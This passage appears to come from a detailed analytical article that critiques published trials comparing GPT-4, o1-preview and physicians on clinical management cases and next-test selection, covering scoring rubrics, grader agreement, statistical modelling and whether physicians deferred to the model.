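The other 46 physicians in the trial could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources. Their mean score was 43.0%, against 35.7% for the physicians without it. The researchers also had GPT-4 answer the cases alone, and its mean score was 43.7%. Brodeur and colleagues compare o1-preview with the medians from these two tests, 41% and 42%.

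### Physicians with ChatGPT Plus

The assisted physicians used GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. The researchers showed them how to open and use it, and a coordinator helped with technical problems, but they got little training in writing prompts. According to *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, this was deliberate, because hospitals introducing chatbots also gave their staff very little of this training. The physicians were free to ignore GPT-4.

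Eleven of the 46 assisted physicians already used GPT at least weekly. Another 20 used it less than once a month, including nine who had tried it at most once. Practiced users might have benefited more from it, but the published results don't include scores by GPT experience.

| Questions | Mean with GPT-4 (%) | Mean without (%) | Estimated difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
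| All | 43.0 | 35.7 | 6.5 (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Management | 40.5 | 33.4 | 6.1 (2.5 to 9.7) |
| Diagnosis | 56.8 | 45.8 | 12.1 (3.1 to 21.0) |
| Recall of facts | 62.9 | 53.8 | 9.6 (−3.1 to 22.3) |
| Specific to the patient | 42.4 | 34.9 | 6.2 (2.4 to 9.9) |
| General | 29.4 | 26.5 | 3.3 (−1.3 to 7.9) |

The estimated differences come from a statistical model, so they don't quite match the gaps between the means. The overall gain of 6.5 percentage points is clearly above zero but modest. In the atrial fibrillation case, it would equal about one and a half points out of 23, less than the two points given for mentioning the patient's preference.

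In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, Goh and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 brought "particular gains in contextual and patient-specific decision-making". The table supports this only weakly, because the gain was larger on patient-specific questions than on general ones but the two intervals overlap heavily. The published abstract does not include the phrase.

### More time and longer answers

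Physicians with GPT-4 spent a mean of 13.4 minutes on each completed case, compared with 11.5 minutes for those without it. The estimated difference was 119 seconds, with a confidence interval from 17 to 221. The physicians with GPT-4 also finished fewer cases in their hour, 178 of a possible 230, compared with 197 for those without it.

The main analysis leaves out unfinished cases, so it doesn't reflect this drawback. If every unfinished case had scored zero, the two means would be about 33% and 31%, a gap of less than three points. That scoring is too harsh on both groups, since an unfinished case can still contain good answers. But busy doctors care how much good work they can do in an hour, and by that measure GPT-4 helped less than the headline difference implies.

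Goh and colleagues checked whether the extra time, or the longer answers people tend to write with a chatbot's help, could account for the better scores:

| Adjustment | Advantage with GPT-4 (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None for time or length | 6.5 | 2.7 to 10.2 |
| Time spent on the case | 5.4 | 1.7 to 9.0 |
| Length of the answers | 3.7 | 0.7 to 6.7 |
| Both | 3.3 | 0.4 to 6.1 |

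Extra time makes little difference, since two more minutes, at about 0.6 points a minute, would add only a little over one point. Goh and colleagues suggest that consulting GPT-4 may also have worked as a "time out" that made physicians stop and think about the patient's circumstances. They propose testing this with another group of physicians who would have no language model but would be prompted to pause and consider other factors. Without such a group, it's hard to separate the value of GPT-4's suggestions from the value of stopping to reflect.

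Length matters more. Scores rose by about 0.3 points for every additional 100 characters, and adjusting for length removes over two-fifths of the assisted physicians' advantage. By these figures, they must have written roughly 900 more characters per case, or about 150 words.

The 3.7-point benefit that remains after adjusting for length may understate the benefit of GPT-4's content. If a physician reads GPT-4's suggestions and adds "check thyroid function" to the plan, the answer becomes both longer and better, and the adjustment attributes some of the improvement to length. Adding 900 characters of padding would gain nothing under the rubric. The analysis can't distinguish between these two kinds of length, so the benefit of GPT-4's content could reasonably be anywhere between the adjusted and unadjusted figures, or a little outside them.

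The researchers ran these checks after seeing the main results. The 2024 preprint had no length analysis. The published adjustment for length covers only the two groups of physicians, not GPT-4's answers. Still, the rate of 0.3 points per 100 characters allows a rough estimate of whether longer answers could explain o1-preview's score.

### Potential harm

GPT-4 made little difference to the harm ratings. Adam Rodman judged 8.5% of responses from physicians using GPT-4 to have a medium likelihood of causing harm and 4.2% a high likelihood, compared with 11.4% and 2.9% for physicians without it. The two categories together made up 12.7% of responses with GPT-4 and 14.3% without.

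He rated the extent of possible harm as mild to moderate in 4.0% of assisted responses and severe in 7.7%, compared with 5.3% and 7.5% without GPT-4. The Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center press release *Better Together* (2025) gives 3.7% instead of 4.0% and presents the mild-to-moderate figure as an advantage for the chatbot users. The published article describes little or no difference between the groups, which is the better reading of one person's ratings.

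The physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher, but their answers were not noticeably safer or more dangerous. This is plausible if using GPT-4 mostly led them to add things they had left out and rarely to drop a bad idea. Goh and colleagues published no harm ratings for the answers GPT-4 wrote alone.

### GPT-4 alone

For the test without physicians, the researchers wrote a "zero-shot" prompt, which contained no sample cases with answers to imitate, and refined it over several versions. The supplement to *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reproduces the prompt for the atrial fibrillation case. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was "an experienced internal medicine physician" taking a test of management skills, and that the patients were not real. They asked it to answer as well as it could, to number its answers to match the questions, and to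 answer yes-or-no questions "directly."

The researchers pasted the entire case below these instructions, so GPT-4 could read about the two-hour episode on day four before it answered the question about day one. The supplement contains only this one prompt, but according to the article, they followed the same procedure for all five cases, pasting in each case along with its questions.

Having the whole case at once doesn't seem to have helped GPT-4 much here. For day one, it suggested a heart ultrasound and electrolyte and thyroid tests, all of which a physician could propose from the first stage alone. When asked whether the patient should start a full-dose blood thinner, it described her episodes as "brief", although the latest had lasted two hours.

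GPT-4 also did not follow the instruction about yes-or-no questions. It wrote that the decision depended on the patient's risks of stroke and bleeding, and that "it's challenging to make a definitive recommendation without additional patient-specific information". But the case gives everything needed to calculate her stroke score, as the high-scoring physician did.

The reply about which drug to use has a worse problem. GPT-4 recommended apixaban or dabigatran, "given her stable renal function (CKD stage II)", but the case doesn't mention chronic kidney disease (CKD). Both drugs still earn full marks, and the rubric has no deduction for inventing a diagnosis.

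The supplement doesn't give this answer's score. Applying the rubric to it gives about 15 of 23 points, or 65%:

| Question | Points for GPT-4's answer | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1: monitoring, tests or treatment | 3 | 4 |
| Day 4: whether to start a blood thinner, and what matters | 5 | 9 |
| Which blood thinner | 3 | 3 |
| Heart monitor at home | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 15 | 23 |

GPT-4 earned five points on the blood-thinner question without making a decision. It got two for naming the stroke score, which it didn't calculate, and three for mentioning a bleeding score and the length and frequency of the episodes. The physician who scored 35% apparently got no points on the same question for answering with a clear "no", a reason and a follow-up plan. A colleague asking for advice on the ward would probably find the physician's reply more useful, even if they disagreed with it.

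This answer scored 65%, well above GPT-4's average, so GPT-4 presumably scored lower on the other cases. The middle half of its scores ranged from 33% to 52%.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers ran each prompt five times, and graders scored the 25 answers blind. GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 0.9 points higher than the physicians who used GPT-4 (95% confidence interval −7.2 to 9.0, P = 0.80) and 7.3 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources (−0.7 to 15.4, P = 0.074).

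GPT-4 alone scored 7.3 points higher than the unassisted physicians, but this difference was not statistically significant, while the assisted physicians' smaller advantage of 6.5 points was. Five answers from the same model to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, as one doctor's would if they took the test five times, so the researchers treated all 25 of GPT-4's answers as coming from a single participant. This is sensible, but comparing one participant with 46 physicians leaves a wide margin of error. GPT-4 probably did score better than the unassisted physicians on these cases, though the trial can't establish that with much confidence. GPT-4 still left much room for improvement on the rubrics, since o1-preview later scored an estimated 41 points higher.

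### Whether physicians deferred to GPT-4

After the *Science* paper came out, Wei Xing, an assistant professor at the University of Sheffield, noted that the assisted physicians' score closely matched that of GPT-4 alone. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, a collection of comments for journalists, Xing wrote that the scores suggested "doctors may unconsciously defer to the AI's answer rather than thinking independently". Xing added that this tendency could become more important as AI becomes routine in clinics.

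Equal averages don't show how much physicians relied on GPT-4. A physician who would have earned 8 of 23 points alone, but took two ideas worth a point each from GPT-4 and rejected the rest, would score 10 points, or 43%. That is almost exactly GPT-4's average, even though the physician did most of the thinking. Another physician could get the same score by copying GPT-4's reply word for word.

Xing's reading has some support. If physicians had kept all their own ideas and added every good one from GPT-4, they should have scored higher than either physicians or GPT-4 alone, unless the two sets of ideas were nearly identical. Evidently they didn't fully combine them. That could be deference, if they copied GPT-4 and dropped their own ideas, but they could also have ignored much of what it suggested.

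The two averages may also differ more than they appear to. Given the confidence interval, GPT-4's true average on these cases could be anywhere from seven points below the assisted physicians' to nine points above.

Physicians' scores varied slightly more with GPT-4 than without it, with standard deviations of 17.3 and 15.5 points respectively. If most physicians had copied GPT-4's answers, their scores should have become more alike, so the figures give no sign of widespread copying. This evidence is weak, because the figures combine five cases of different difficulty and physicians may have received different replies.

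The companion trial of diagnosis is more informative. GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% on those cases, while physicians who could use it scored 76%, only two points above physicians who couldn't. Physicians who deferred to GPT-4 would have done much better. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists several explanations the trial's researchers proposed, including poor prompts and physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. None has been tested. Physicians might also behave differently when a question has no clear right answer. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another 2026 review, notes that the two trials' results could differ because of the tasks, the available information, the scoring or how physicians used the model.

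The best evidence about what physicians actually did comes from their chat logs. Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, examined logs from both trials, including 158 completed management cases by 42 of the 46 assisted physicians. They sorted the cases by how much of the text a physician gave GPT-4:

- Some physicians copied in the whole case.
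- Some copied only the parts they thought relevant.
- Some summarized the case in their own words.
- Some typed short queries, as they would into a search engine.

Physicians most often prompted GPT-4 by copying in the whole case or typing short queries. On each management case, two to five physicians didn't use GPT-4.

A physician who copies the whole case into GPT-4 has more room to defer to its plan than one who looks up a single fact and never asks for a plan. Siden and colleagues expected higher scores when physicians gave GPT-4 more of the case, but no approach did significantly better than the others. Physicians chose their own approach, though, and may have relied on GPT-4 most when they found a case difficult, which could hide a benefit. The researchers also didn't compare GPT-4's replies with the physicians' answers, so their analysis can't show how much of the advice ended up in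 those answers.

They also interviewed 22 physicians who had used GPT-4 on three practice cases, one of them about management. The physicians generally disliked its management advice, which they found too broad or insensitive to the particular patient and hospital, and said they relied more on their own experience. One had tried summarizing a case to avoid feeling that they were "outsourcing all of my thinking". *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge* (Kerman, Siden and colleagues, 2026), a separate analysis of interviews with 22 physicians, describes the "physician as filter", who uses their own knowledge to decide which parts of a reply to keep. The physicians had limited trust in GPT-4, especially when it gave no references.

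These accounts make it unlikely that physicians usually deferred to GPT-4 deliberately. They are weaker evidence against unconscious deference, which Xing suggested, because people can't report an influence they haven't noticed. A physician might sincerely believe they had checked GPT-4's plan even though reading it first had stopped them from thinking of another.

A better test would record each physician's plan before and after they see the model's advice. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) did this with a chest pain case. Physicians were willing to change their first decisions after advice from GPT-4, and their decisions became more accurate. But it is reasonable to change a decision after good advice, so this still doesn't show whether the physicians deferred to the model or used their own judgment.

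Researchers could test whether physicians were judging GPT-4's suggestions or deferring to them by deliberately mixing errors into its replies. Physicians who judged each suggestion would keep the good ones and reject many of the errors, while those who deferred would adopt both. The management trial may contain a small natural version of this test, since GPT-4 sometimes made things up. If an invented kidney disease appeared in an assisted physician's log and then in their answer, that would be much stronger evidence of deference than similar average scores for assisted physicians and GPT-4 alone.

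## o1-preview on the management cases, 2024 to 2026

For the *Science* paper, Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview the five cases that the physicians and GPT-4 had answered, using the trial's prompt and rubrics. They collected three answers to each case, 15 in all. The median score was 89%, and they estimate that the model scored 41 to 48 percentage points higher than each of the trial's three groups.

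### Running the model

o1-preview got the same prompt as GPT-4, including the request to answer yes-or-no questions directly, so better instructions can't explain its higher score. If anything, the prompt should have suited GPT-4 better, because the trial's researchers had refined it for that model.

The comparison with physicians is less even, because the physicians saw each case in stages. Brodeur and colleagues write that they gave the model each vignette followed by the questions, which suggests that o1-preview, like GPT-4, could read the whole case before answering any questions.

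The article doesn't give the model's settings for these cases. allenlimd writes that the paper's runs took place between September 2024 and August 2025, with "reasoning effort" set to high and a maximum output of 65,536 tokens (short chunks of text), or roughly 50,000 English words. Reasoning effort controls how much work the model does before it answers, so a high setting should show a model near its best.

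These settings may not apply to the management cases, though. The paper used both o1-preview and the full o1, and allenlimd doesn't specify which model or experiment the settings belong to.

The article doesn't reproduce any of o1-preview's 15 answers, so readers can't tell from it whether o1-preview ever invented a diagnosis or avoided a decision, as GPT-4 did in the atrial fibrillation case.

### Two new graders

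Two physicians scored o1-preview's answers, and a third settled their disagreements. Neither of the two was among the three graders who had scored the physicians and GPT-4.

The graders' kappa of 0.71 is a little below the trial's pooled kappa of 0.80, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were less careful. Kappa tends to fall when answers are similar in quality, because graders have fewer large differences to agree on. The middle half of o1-preview's scores covered 12 points, compared with 25 for physicians with conventional resources. Fifteen answers is also a small sample for measuring agreement, and kappa in the trial ranged from 0.58 to 0.90 across cases.

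It's less clear whether the graders knew they were scoring a model. In the emergency room experiment, Brodeur and colleagues hid the source of each list of diagnoses and asked the two graders to guess it. One answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%, so the blinding evidently worked. The article describes nothing similar for the management cases. The researchers collected no new answers from physicians, so unless they mixed in earlier physician answers, everything the graders read came from o1-preview.

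A grader who knows this could be generous with a vague answer or unusually strict, and the rubrics leave some room for both. For example, one point in the atrial fibrillation case is for evaluating "additional triggers", such as pain and constipation, and a grader has to decide whether a general remark about looking for causes is enough.

Knowing which answers came from o1-preview could account for part of the 48-percentage-point gap, but the graders would have had to ignore the rubric to produce most of it. The atrial fibrillation case was worth 23 points, so the gap is about 11 points. If the graders had given o1-preview one undeserved point on each of the case's four questions, its score would have risen by only 17 percentage points.

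The researchers could check this fairly easily by giving the new graders a sample of physicians' answers from the trial, mixed with o1-preview's and in the same format, and comparing the new scores with the old ones. This would reveal any favoritism toward the model and any general difference in strictness between the two sets of graders.

### From 86% to 89%

The management result went through three public versions:

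| Version | Answers per case | Median (%) | Middle half (%) | Emergency room study | "Superhuman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, December 2024 | 1 | 86 | 82–87 | No | Yes |
| Revised preprint, June 2025 | 1 | 86 | 82–87 | Yes | Yes |
| *Science*, April 2026 | 3 | 89 | 79–91 | Yes | No |

The first version came out within about three months of o1-preview's release. o1-preview answered each of five cases once, so the median and quartiles summarize only five scores. The median is the third highest score, and by the usual method of calculating quartiles, the lower and upper quartiles are the second lowest and second highest. Three scores were therefore about 82%, 86% and 87%, one was no higher than 82%, and one was no lower than 87%.

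Five answers are a small sample, and a single lucky or unlucky one would have made up a fifth of the evidence. The *Science* version reduces this problem by using 15 answers, and the result changed little. The median rose by three percentage points, less than one point is worth in the atrial fibrillation case. The middle half of the scores became wider, probably because 15 answers show more of the real variation than five.

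*Science* received the manuscript on 2 June 2025 and accepted it on 23 February 2026. The June 2025 preprint still had one answer per case, so the researchers probably added the others while the paper was under review. If allenlimd's dates cover all the runs, the runs were finished by August 2025. It is unclear from the article whether the three answers include the original one or replace it.

Between the preprint and the published article, the wording changed more than the numbers did. The December 2024 preprint had "superhuman" in its title, and the June 2025 abstract still used the word for the model's performance on both diagnosis and management. In the published article, Brodeur and colleagues write that language models "have eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning" and do not use "superhuman". The article also lacks an earlier caveat about the model's wordy answers.

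The new wording is easier to defend, because a model can beat physicians on a benchmark without being better at the work the benchmark is supposed to represent, and the management benchmark consists of five written cases. The median had risen in the meantime, so a lower score can't explain the softer wording.

### The published margins

Brodeur and colleagues compare o1-preview with each of the trial's groups separately, and all three differences are statistically significant (P < 0.001). The values in the last two columns of the table are approximate, derived by adding each margin to the group's mean in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*.

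| o1-preview compared with | Margin (points) | 95% confidence interval | Group's mean in the trial (%) | Implied o1-preview mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 41.0 | 28.7 to 53.4 | 43.7 | 84.7 |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 41.9 | 31.8 to 52.0 | 43.0 | 84.9 |
| Physicians with conventional resources | 48.4 | 38.3 to 58.5 | 35.7 | 84.1 |

TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work* gave the three margins without their intervals, which makes them look much more exact than they are. The published interval for the advantage over GPT-4, for example, runs from under 30 points to over 50.

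The margins fit well with the earlier results, so adding o1-preview to the analysis evidently left the older comparisons as they were. Subtracting 41.9 from 48.4 gives 6.5 points, exactly the trial's estimate of how much GPT-4 helped physicians. Subtracting 41.0 from 48.4 puts GPT-4 alone 7.4 points above unassisted physicians, compared with 7.3 in the trial.

The implied mean for o1-preview is about 84 or 85%, four or five points below its median of 89%. The three estimates differ slightly because the margins come from a statistical model and aren't simple differences between means.

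The medians are 55 points apart while the estimated difference is 48.4 because very low scores pull down the mean but not the median. An answer can score at most 11 points above o1-preview's median of 89%, but it can fall much further below. A few weaker answers would be enough to bring o1-preview's mean down to 84 or 85%, and they might even be the three answers to a single difficult case.

The physicians' scores are skewed in the opposite direction from o1-preview's. Their mean of 35.7% is slightly above their median of 34.4% because some physicians did much better than the rest. Using means instead of medians therefore reduces the difference between o1-preview and the physicians by 6.2 points, from 54.6 (unrounded) to 48.4. About 4.9 of those points come from o1-preview's mean being lower than its median, and 1.3 from the physicians' mean being higher than theirs.

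For most purposes, 48 points is the better figure to quote because it uses all the scores and comes with an interval. The 55-point figure is also correct, but it compares one typical answer with another, so it doesn't reflect o1-preview's weaker answers.

### The mixed-effects model

The estimates come from a linear mixed-effects model, a standard method for data in which some scores are related to each other. The scores here are related in two ways, since many people answered each case and each person answered several cases. As the preprint describes it, the model can be written as:

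$$\text{score} = \beta_{\text{group}} + u_{\text{case}} + v_{\text{participant, attempt}} + \varepsilon$$

- $\beta_{\text{group}}$ is the average for the group: o1-preview, GPT-4 alone, physicians with GPT-4, or physicians with conventional resources. It is a "fixed effect", meaning that the model estimates a separate value for each group. The published margins are the differences between these values.
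- $u_{\text{case}}$ is an adjustment for how hard the case is. It is a "random intercept", which means the model treats the five adjustments as draws from a bell curve centered on zero. A hard case lowers the expected score of all four groups by the same amount.
- $v_{\text{participant, attempt}}$ is another random intercept, for whoever is answering. A physician attempted each case only once, so this is simply an adjustment for how good that physician is compared with the rest of the group. For the language models, "attempt" is the number of the run.
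- $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains, such as a physician happening to know one topic particularly well.

Suppose physicians with conventional resources average 36%. One who usually scores 6 points above that average answers a case that is 10 points harder than average, and has a slightly bad day that lowers the score by 2 points. The model would break down the score as 36 + 6 − 10 − 2 = 30%.

The case adjustment is useful because the physicians didn't all finish the same cases. Across both groups in the trial, they completed about 4.1 of the five on average, while o1-preview answered all five. If many physicians had run out of time before a hard case, their unadjusted average would be too high for a fair comparison with the model's. The adjustment removes much of this problem by estimating each case's difficulty from everyone who answered it.

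The statistical model adjusts for participant because the 197 completed cases did not come from 197 separate physicians. An unusually thorough physician's answers will all tend to score well, so a second or third answer from that physician adds less new information than an answer from someone else.

### How the three runs count

This structure fits physicians better than it fits a language model. When a physician answers five cases, the same person writes all five answers. When researchers run o1-preview three times on each case, the second answer about atrial fibrillation has no special connection with the second answer about weight loss. All 15 answers come from the same model, and the three answers to any one case are likely to be especially similar.

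For this reason, the trial's researchers treated all of GPT-4's answers as coming from one participant, and the preprint also describes o1-preview as one individual. But the preprint's formula adjusts for each combination of individual and attempt, not for the individual as a whole. o1-preview's three runs would therefore count much like three physicians who had each finished all five cases.

The published intervals are consistent with each run having been counted as a separate participant. In the trial, GPT-4's five runs gave an interval of about 8 points either side of its estimated lead over unassisted physicians. o1-preview's three runs give about 10. If runs count as participants, the second interval should be roughly √(5/3), or 1.29, times as wide as the first, and it is about 1.25 times as wide. The interval for o1-preview against GPT-4 is wider still, at about 12 points either side,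 because both models have only a few runs.

By the same reasoning, one run would have given an interval of roughly 17 points either side of o1-preview's lead over physicians with conventional resources, and 100 runs would have given about 3. These calculations are rough, but they show that the researchers could make the estimate look almost as exact as they liked by running the model more times on the same patient cases.

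For the six landmark cases, Brodeur and colleagues generated only one o1-preview answer per case, and its lead of 20.2 points narrowly missed significance, with an interval of about 21 points either way. Three runs on the same six cases, with the same average score, would have narrowed the interval to roughly 12 points either way and made the difference significant.

The interval is probably too wide, however, for predicting how o1-preview would do if someone ran it again on these five cases. The formula uses one spread for all participants, nearly all of whom are physicians, so it assumes that o1-preview's runs differ from each other about as much as physicians do. The model is probably more consistent than that.

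### What five cases allow

Most readers instead want to know how o1-preview would do on other cases. The main source of uncertainty is then the choice of cases, and the statistical model as described accounts for only part of it. It lets difficulty vary from case to case but treats o1-preview's advantage as the same on all of them.

The scores make that assumption doubtful. Physicians' scores differed greatly by case in an additional analysis in the supplement to *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. The F statistic, which compares the variation between cases with the remaining variation, was 102 (P < 0.001). A value near 1 would mean that the cases were about equally hard. o1-preview's scores, meanwhile, were mostly high and fairly close together.

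Suppose physicians average 50% on an easy case and 25% on a hard one, while o1-preview scores 85% on both. Its advantage is 35 points on the easy case and 60 on the hard one. The statistical model can estimate only a single advantage, about 48 points, and treats the difference between cases as noise. It would also estimate a single advantage if o1-preview were far ahead on four cases and level with physicians on the fifth.

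The same supplement reports a test of whether the benefit of having GPT-4 differed by case, with no clear sign of a difference in total scores (P = 0.08). This offers only limited reassurance about o1-preview, because GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by just a few points, which left little room for the benefit to vary, while o1-preview's 48-point advantage can vary much more.

If we assume that o1-preview's advantage varied from case to case with a standard deviation of 15 points, five cases would leave an uncertainty of about 19 points either way. The interval for its advantage on similar cases would then run from about 30 to 67 points, instead of 38.3 to 58.5. More runs on the same cases would not narrow it, but twenty cases with the same spread would reduce the uncertainty to about 7 points.

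A mixed-effects model can include a term that lets o1-preview's advantage vary by case. With only five cases, the estimate of that variation would be imprecise, but still worth reporting alongside o1-preview's average score on each case. Readers could then see whether the lead was similar across cases or came mainly from two or three with long rubrics.

Even the wider interval is far above zero, so the small number of cases gives little reason to doubt that o1-preview scores higher than these physicians on questions of this kind, marked in this way, though it makes the exact size of the lead much less certain. The interval also doesn't account for other kinds of cases. All five involve decisions with no clear right answer, whereas for many hospital patients the next step is routine. Physicians might do much better on routine cases, which would leave o1-preview less room to outscore them.

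## o1-preview choosing the next diagnostic test, 2024 to 2026

Expert panels set the standard for a good answer in the Grey Matters cases, but for the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) case conferences, Brodeur and colleagues used what the hospital had actually done. These cases come from live conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital. *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) explains that an expert, usually one who had no part in the patient's care, receives a written summary and reasons toward a diagnosis. The published case then reports which tests the patient had and what they found.

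o1-preview read the summary and listed possible diagnoses. In the same conversation, the researchers then asked it: "What diagnostic tests would you order next given this differential?" (A differential is a list of possible diagnoses.) Two physicians compared each plan with the hospital's and scored it on a scale that Brodeur and colleagues define in their preprint:

- 2 points if the tests were appropriate and nearly identical to the hospital's
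- 1 point if they would have been helpful, or would have found the diagnosis by a different route
- 0 points if they would have been unhelpful

The researchers started with 143 cases published from 2021 to September 2024 and left out seven in which it made no sense to ask for a next test. Of the plans for the remaining 136 cases, 119 (87.5%) scored 2, 15 (11%) scored 1 and two (1.5%) scored 0. The margin of error on the 87.5% is about six points either way.

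Neither physicians nor GPT-4 chose tests for these cases, although GPT-4 had earlier attempted 70 of them for diagnosis. The result therefore can't show that o1-preview chooses tests better than either of them. A typical internist given the same summaries might match the hospital's plan 60% of the time or 95% of the time. The patients' own doctors can't serve as a comparison group, because the model was scored against their plan and could at best equal it. In the published cases, the expert often ends the discussion by proposing a test, which graders could easily score on the same scale for comparison.

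The task is also closer to diagnosis than to most decisions on a ward. The summary usually stops just before the decisive test, after the patient has had many others, so the next test is often meant to confirm a particular disease. A model with the right disease on its list can usually name that test from textbook knowledge. These cases don't cover the different problem of deciding whether a patient with vague symptoms needs any tests at all.

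### High agreement with a low kappa

The two physicians agreed on the score in 113 of 130 cases (87%), but their kappa was only 0.26. Brodeur and colleagues attribute the low kappa to "severe class imbalance", meaning that nearly all the plans got the same score.

The simplified example in the table shows how this happens. It uses the real totals of 130 cases and 113 agreements, but the split within them is invented, and it combines scores of 0 and 1 into "lower score".

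| | Grader B: top score | Grader B: lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A: top score | 109 | 9 |
| Grader A: lower score | 8 | 4 |

Grader A gives the top score to 118 plans (90.8%) and grader B to 117 (90%). Suppose they had handed out those scores at random, without reading anything. They would both have given the top score 81.7% of the time (0.908 × 0.90) and both a lower score 0.9% of the time, so they would have agreed on 82.6% of plans by luck. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

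$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.869 - 0.826}{1 - 0.826} \approx 0.25$$

This is very close to the published 0.26, which is a weighted kappa on all three scores. If the graders had agreed on the same number of plans, but about half the plans had been poor, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa about 0.74.

A low kappa is therefore compatible with careful grading. In the invented table, though, 21 plans were marked down by at least one grader, and the graders agreed on only four of those. Graders like these can establish that most plans were good, but they are much less reliable at identifying the bad ones. If every disagreement had gone against the model, 84% of its plans would have had the top score, and if every one had gone in its favor, 97% would. The real graders settled their differences by discussion, so the exact figure of 87.5% depends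 somewhat on those discussions.

### Three published plans

The preprint prints one plan for each score, next to the hospital's own.

The plan that scored 2 was for a patient with low blood phosphate and several broken bones. The hospital first measured phosphate in blood and urine. The kidneys were excreting 11.6% of the phosphate, when less than 5% is normal for someone with low phosphate. This pointed to FGF23, a hormone that makes the kidneys discard phosphate, and a blood test confirmed that it was raised. The hospital then used a special PET scan to look for a tumor producing the hormone, and the strongest signal came from the top of the left thigh bone.

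o1-preview named all three of these steps: the phosphate calculation, the FGF23 level and the same type of PET scan. It also listed about ten other tests, including celiac disease serology, a whole-body MRI, a genetic panel and possibly a bone biopsy. The hospital worked in sequence, with each result justifying the next test, while the model gave a single list. Its closing summary did put confirming the FGF23 level and finding its source first, but the order of the tests had no effect on the score as defined.

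The plan that scored 1 was for a patient with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The hospital's first test was CT enterography, a CT scan for which the patient drinks a large volume of contrast fluid to make the bowel visible. The scan showed at least 20 cm of thickened small intestine. o1-preview correctly ranked Crohn's disease as the most likely diagnosis and suggested a colonoscopy with biopsies, an ordinary abdominal CT with contrast, and MR enterography, the MRI equivalent of the hospital's scan.

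According to the case discussion, either CT or MR enterography is acceptable for suspected Crohn's disease. CT is faster and easier to get, while MRI avoids radiation and shows disease activity in more detail. The lost point therefore seems a little harsh, although only plans nearly identical to the hospital's are supposed to get 2 points. Another grader could reasonably have given this plan a 2, and borderline plans like it may account for many of the disagreements.

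By allenlimd's count, the same plan lists more than 30 tests in eight categories. They include serology for leptospirosis and Lyme disease, an antibody test for lupus, joint imaging and, if the doctors suspected leukemia, a bone marrow biopsy. One category is for consultations with four kinds of specialist. Complement levels, a blood test of the immune system, appear twice.

The plan that scored 0 was for a patient with encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function. The key test was her blood ammonia level, because ammonia can impair the brain. It was 90 µmol per liter, above the normal limit of 48, and later reached 107. The result led her doctors to look for causes of high ammonia other than cirrhosis, the usual one.

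o1-preview suggested 20 items and never mentioned ammonia. It sorted most of them into first-, second- and third-line tests, beginning with a stool test for protein loss through the gut, antibody levels, electrolytes, copper and a nutritional assessment. It evidently had a bowel or nutritional disorder in mind, and a long list of tests for the wrong group of diseases doesn't help much. An ammonia level is an ordinary blood test, although the sample has to go on ice and reach the laboratory immediately. This is a more serious mistake than ordering one enterography instead of the other, because a doctor following the plan could have spent days on scans and biopsies without finding the problem.

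### What surplus tests cost

The phosphate plan got full marks despite ten extra tests, which "nearly identical to the case plan" should rule out if taken literally. The graders evidently looked for the hospital's tests in the model's list and ignored the rest. allenlimd uses the Crohn's plan to argue that this kind of scoring rewards breadth over precision. The criticism is fair even though that plan lost a point, because the graders seem to have deducted it for a missing scan, not for the 30 tests the plan listed.

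Under this scoring, a longer list can only help. A model unsure which of five tests is right can name all five and score the same as a model that knows which is right. Listing more tests has limits, as the ammonia case shows, but the 87.5% measures how often the plan included the right tests, which is easier than picking them out.

Extra tests burden patients. A colonoscopy requires bowel preparation and usually sedation, and a bone marrow biopsy hurts. Even simple blood tests can mislead, because laboratories commonly set normal ranges so that about 5% of healthy people fall outside them. If 30 independent tests each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a patient would have a 79% chance of at least one, and each false alarm can lead to more tests. Brodeur and colleagues didn't measure any of these effects, though later researchers have scored test ordering by cost.

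Buckley and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the Science study's, made the rule about surplus tests explicit in a larger benchmark of 377 NEJM case conferences published from 2015 to February 2025. They gave 2 points to any plan that "matches, or is a superset of" the hospital's. By their measure, OpenAI's o3 chose an appropriate next test in 98% of cases, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in 94% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92%. The 98% for o3 does not show a ten-point improvement on o1-preview, because "appropriate" may include plans that scored 1, and counting those would put o1-preview at 98.5%.

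The grader in this benchmark was a language model, GPT-4.1. Buckley and colleagues checked it against 112 scores by two physicians from an earlier study and found that it agreed with 84% of them, which they call high concordance. This is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 can recognize a bad plan, because the same imbalance in scores that lowers kappa also raises the agreement rate. If the 112 scores had the same mix as o1-preview's 136, a grader that gave every plan 2 points would have agreed with about 87.5% of them.

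### The landmark cases

Next steps also counted toward the overall diagnosis score in the six landmark cases. These cases come from a set of 105 written for the 1994 study of computer diagnosis. For their trial of diagnosis, Goh and colleagues had four physicians read at least 50 cases each and agree on six, avoiding any that were too simple or extremely rare. They updated the laboratory units and replaced phrases that would give the answer away, such as "livedo reticularis", which became a purple, red, lacy rash.

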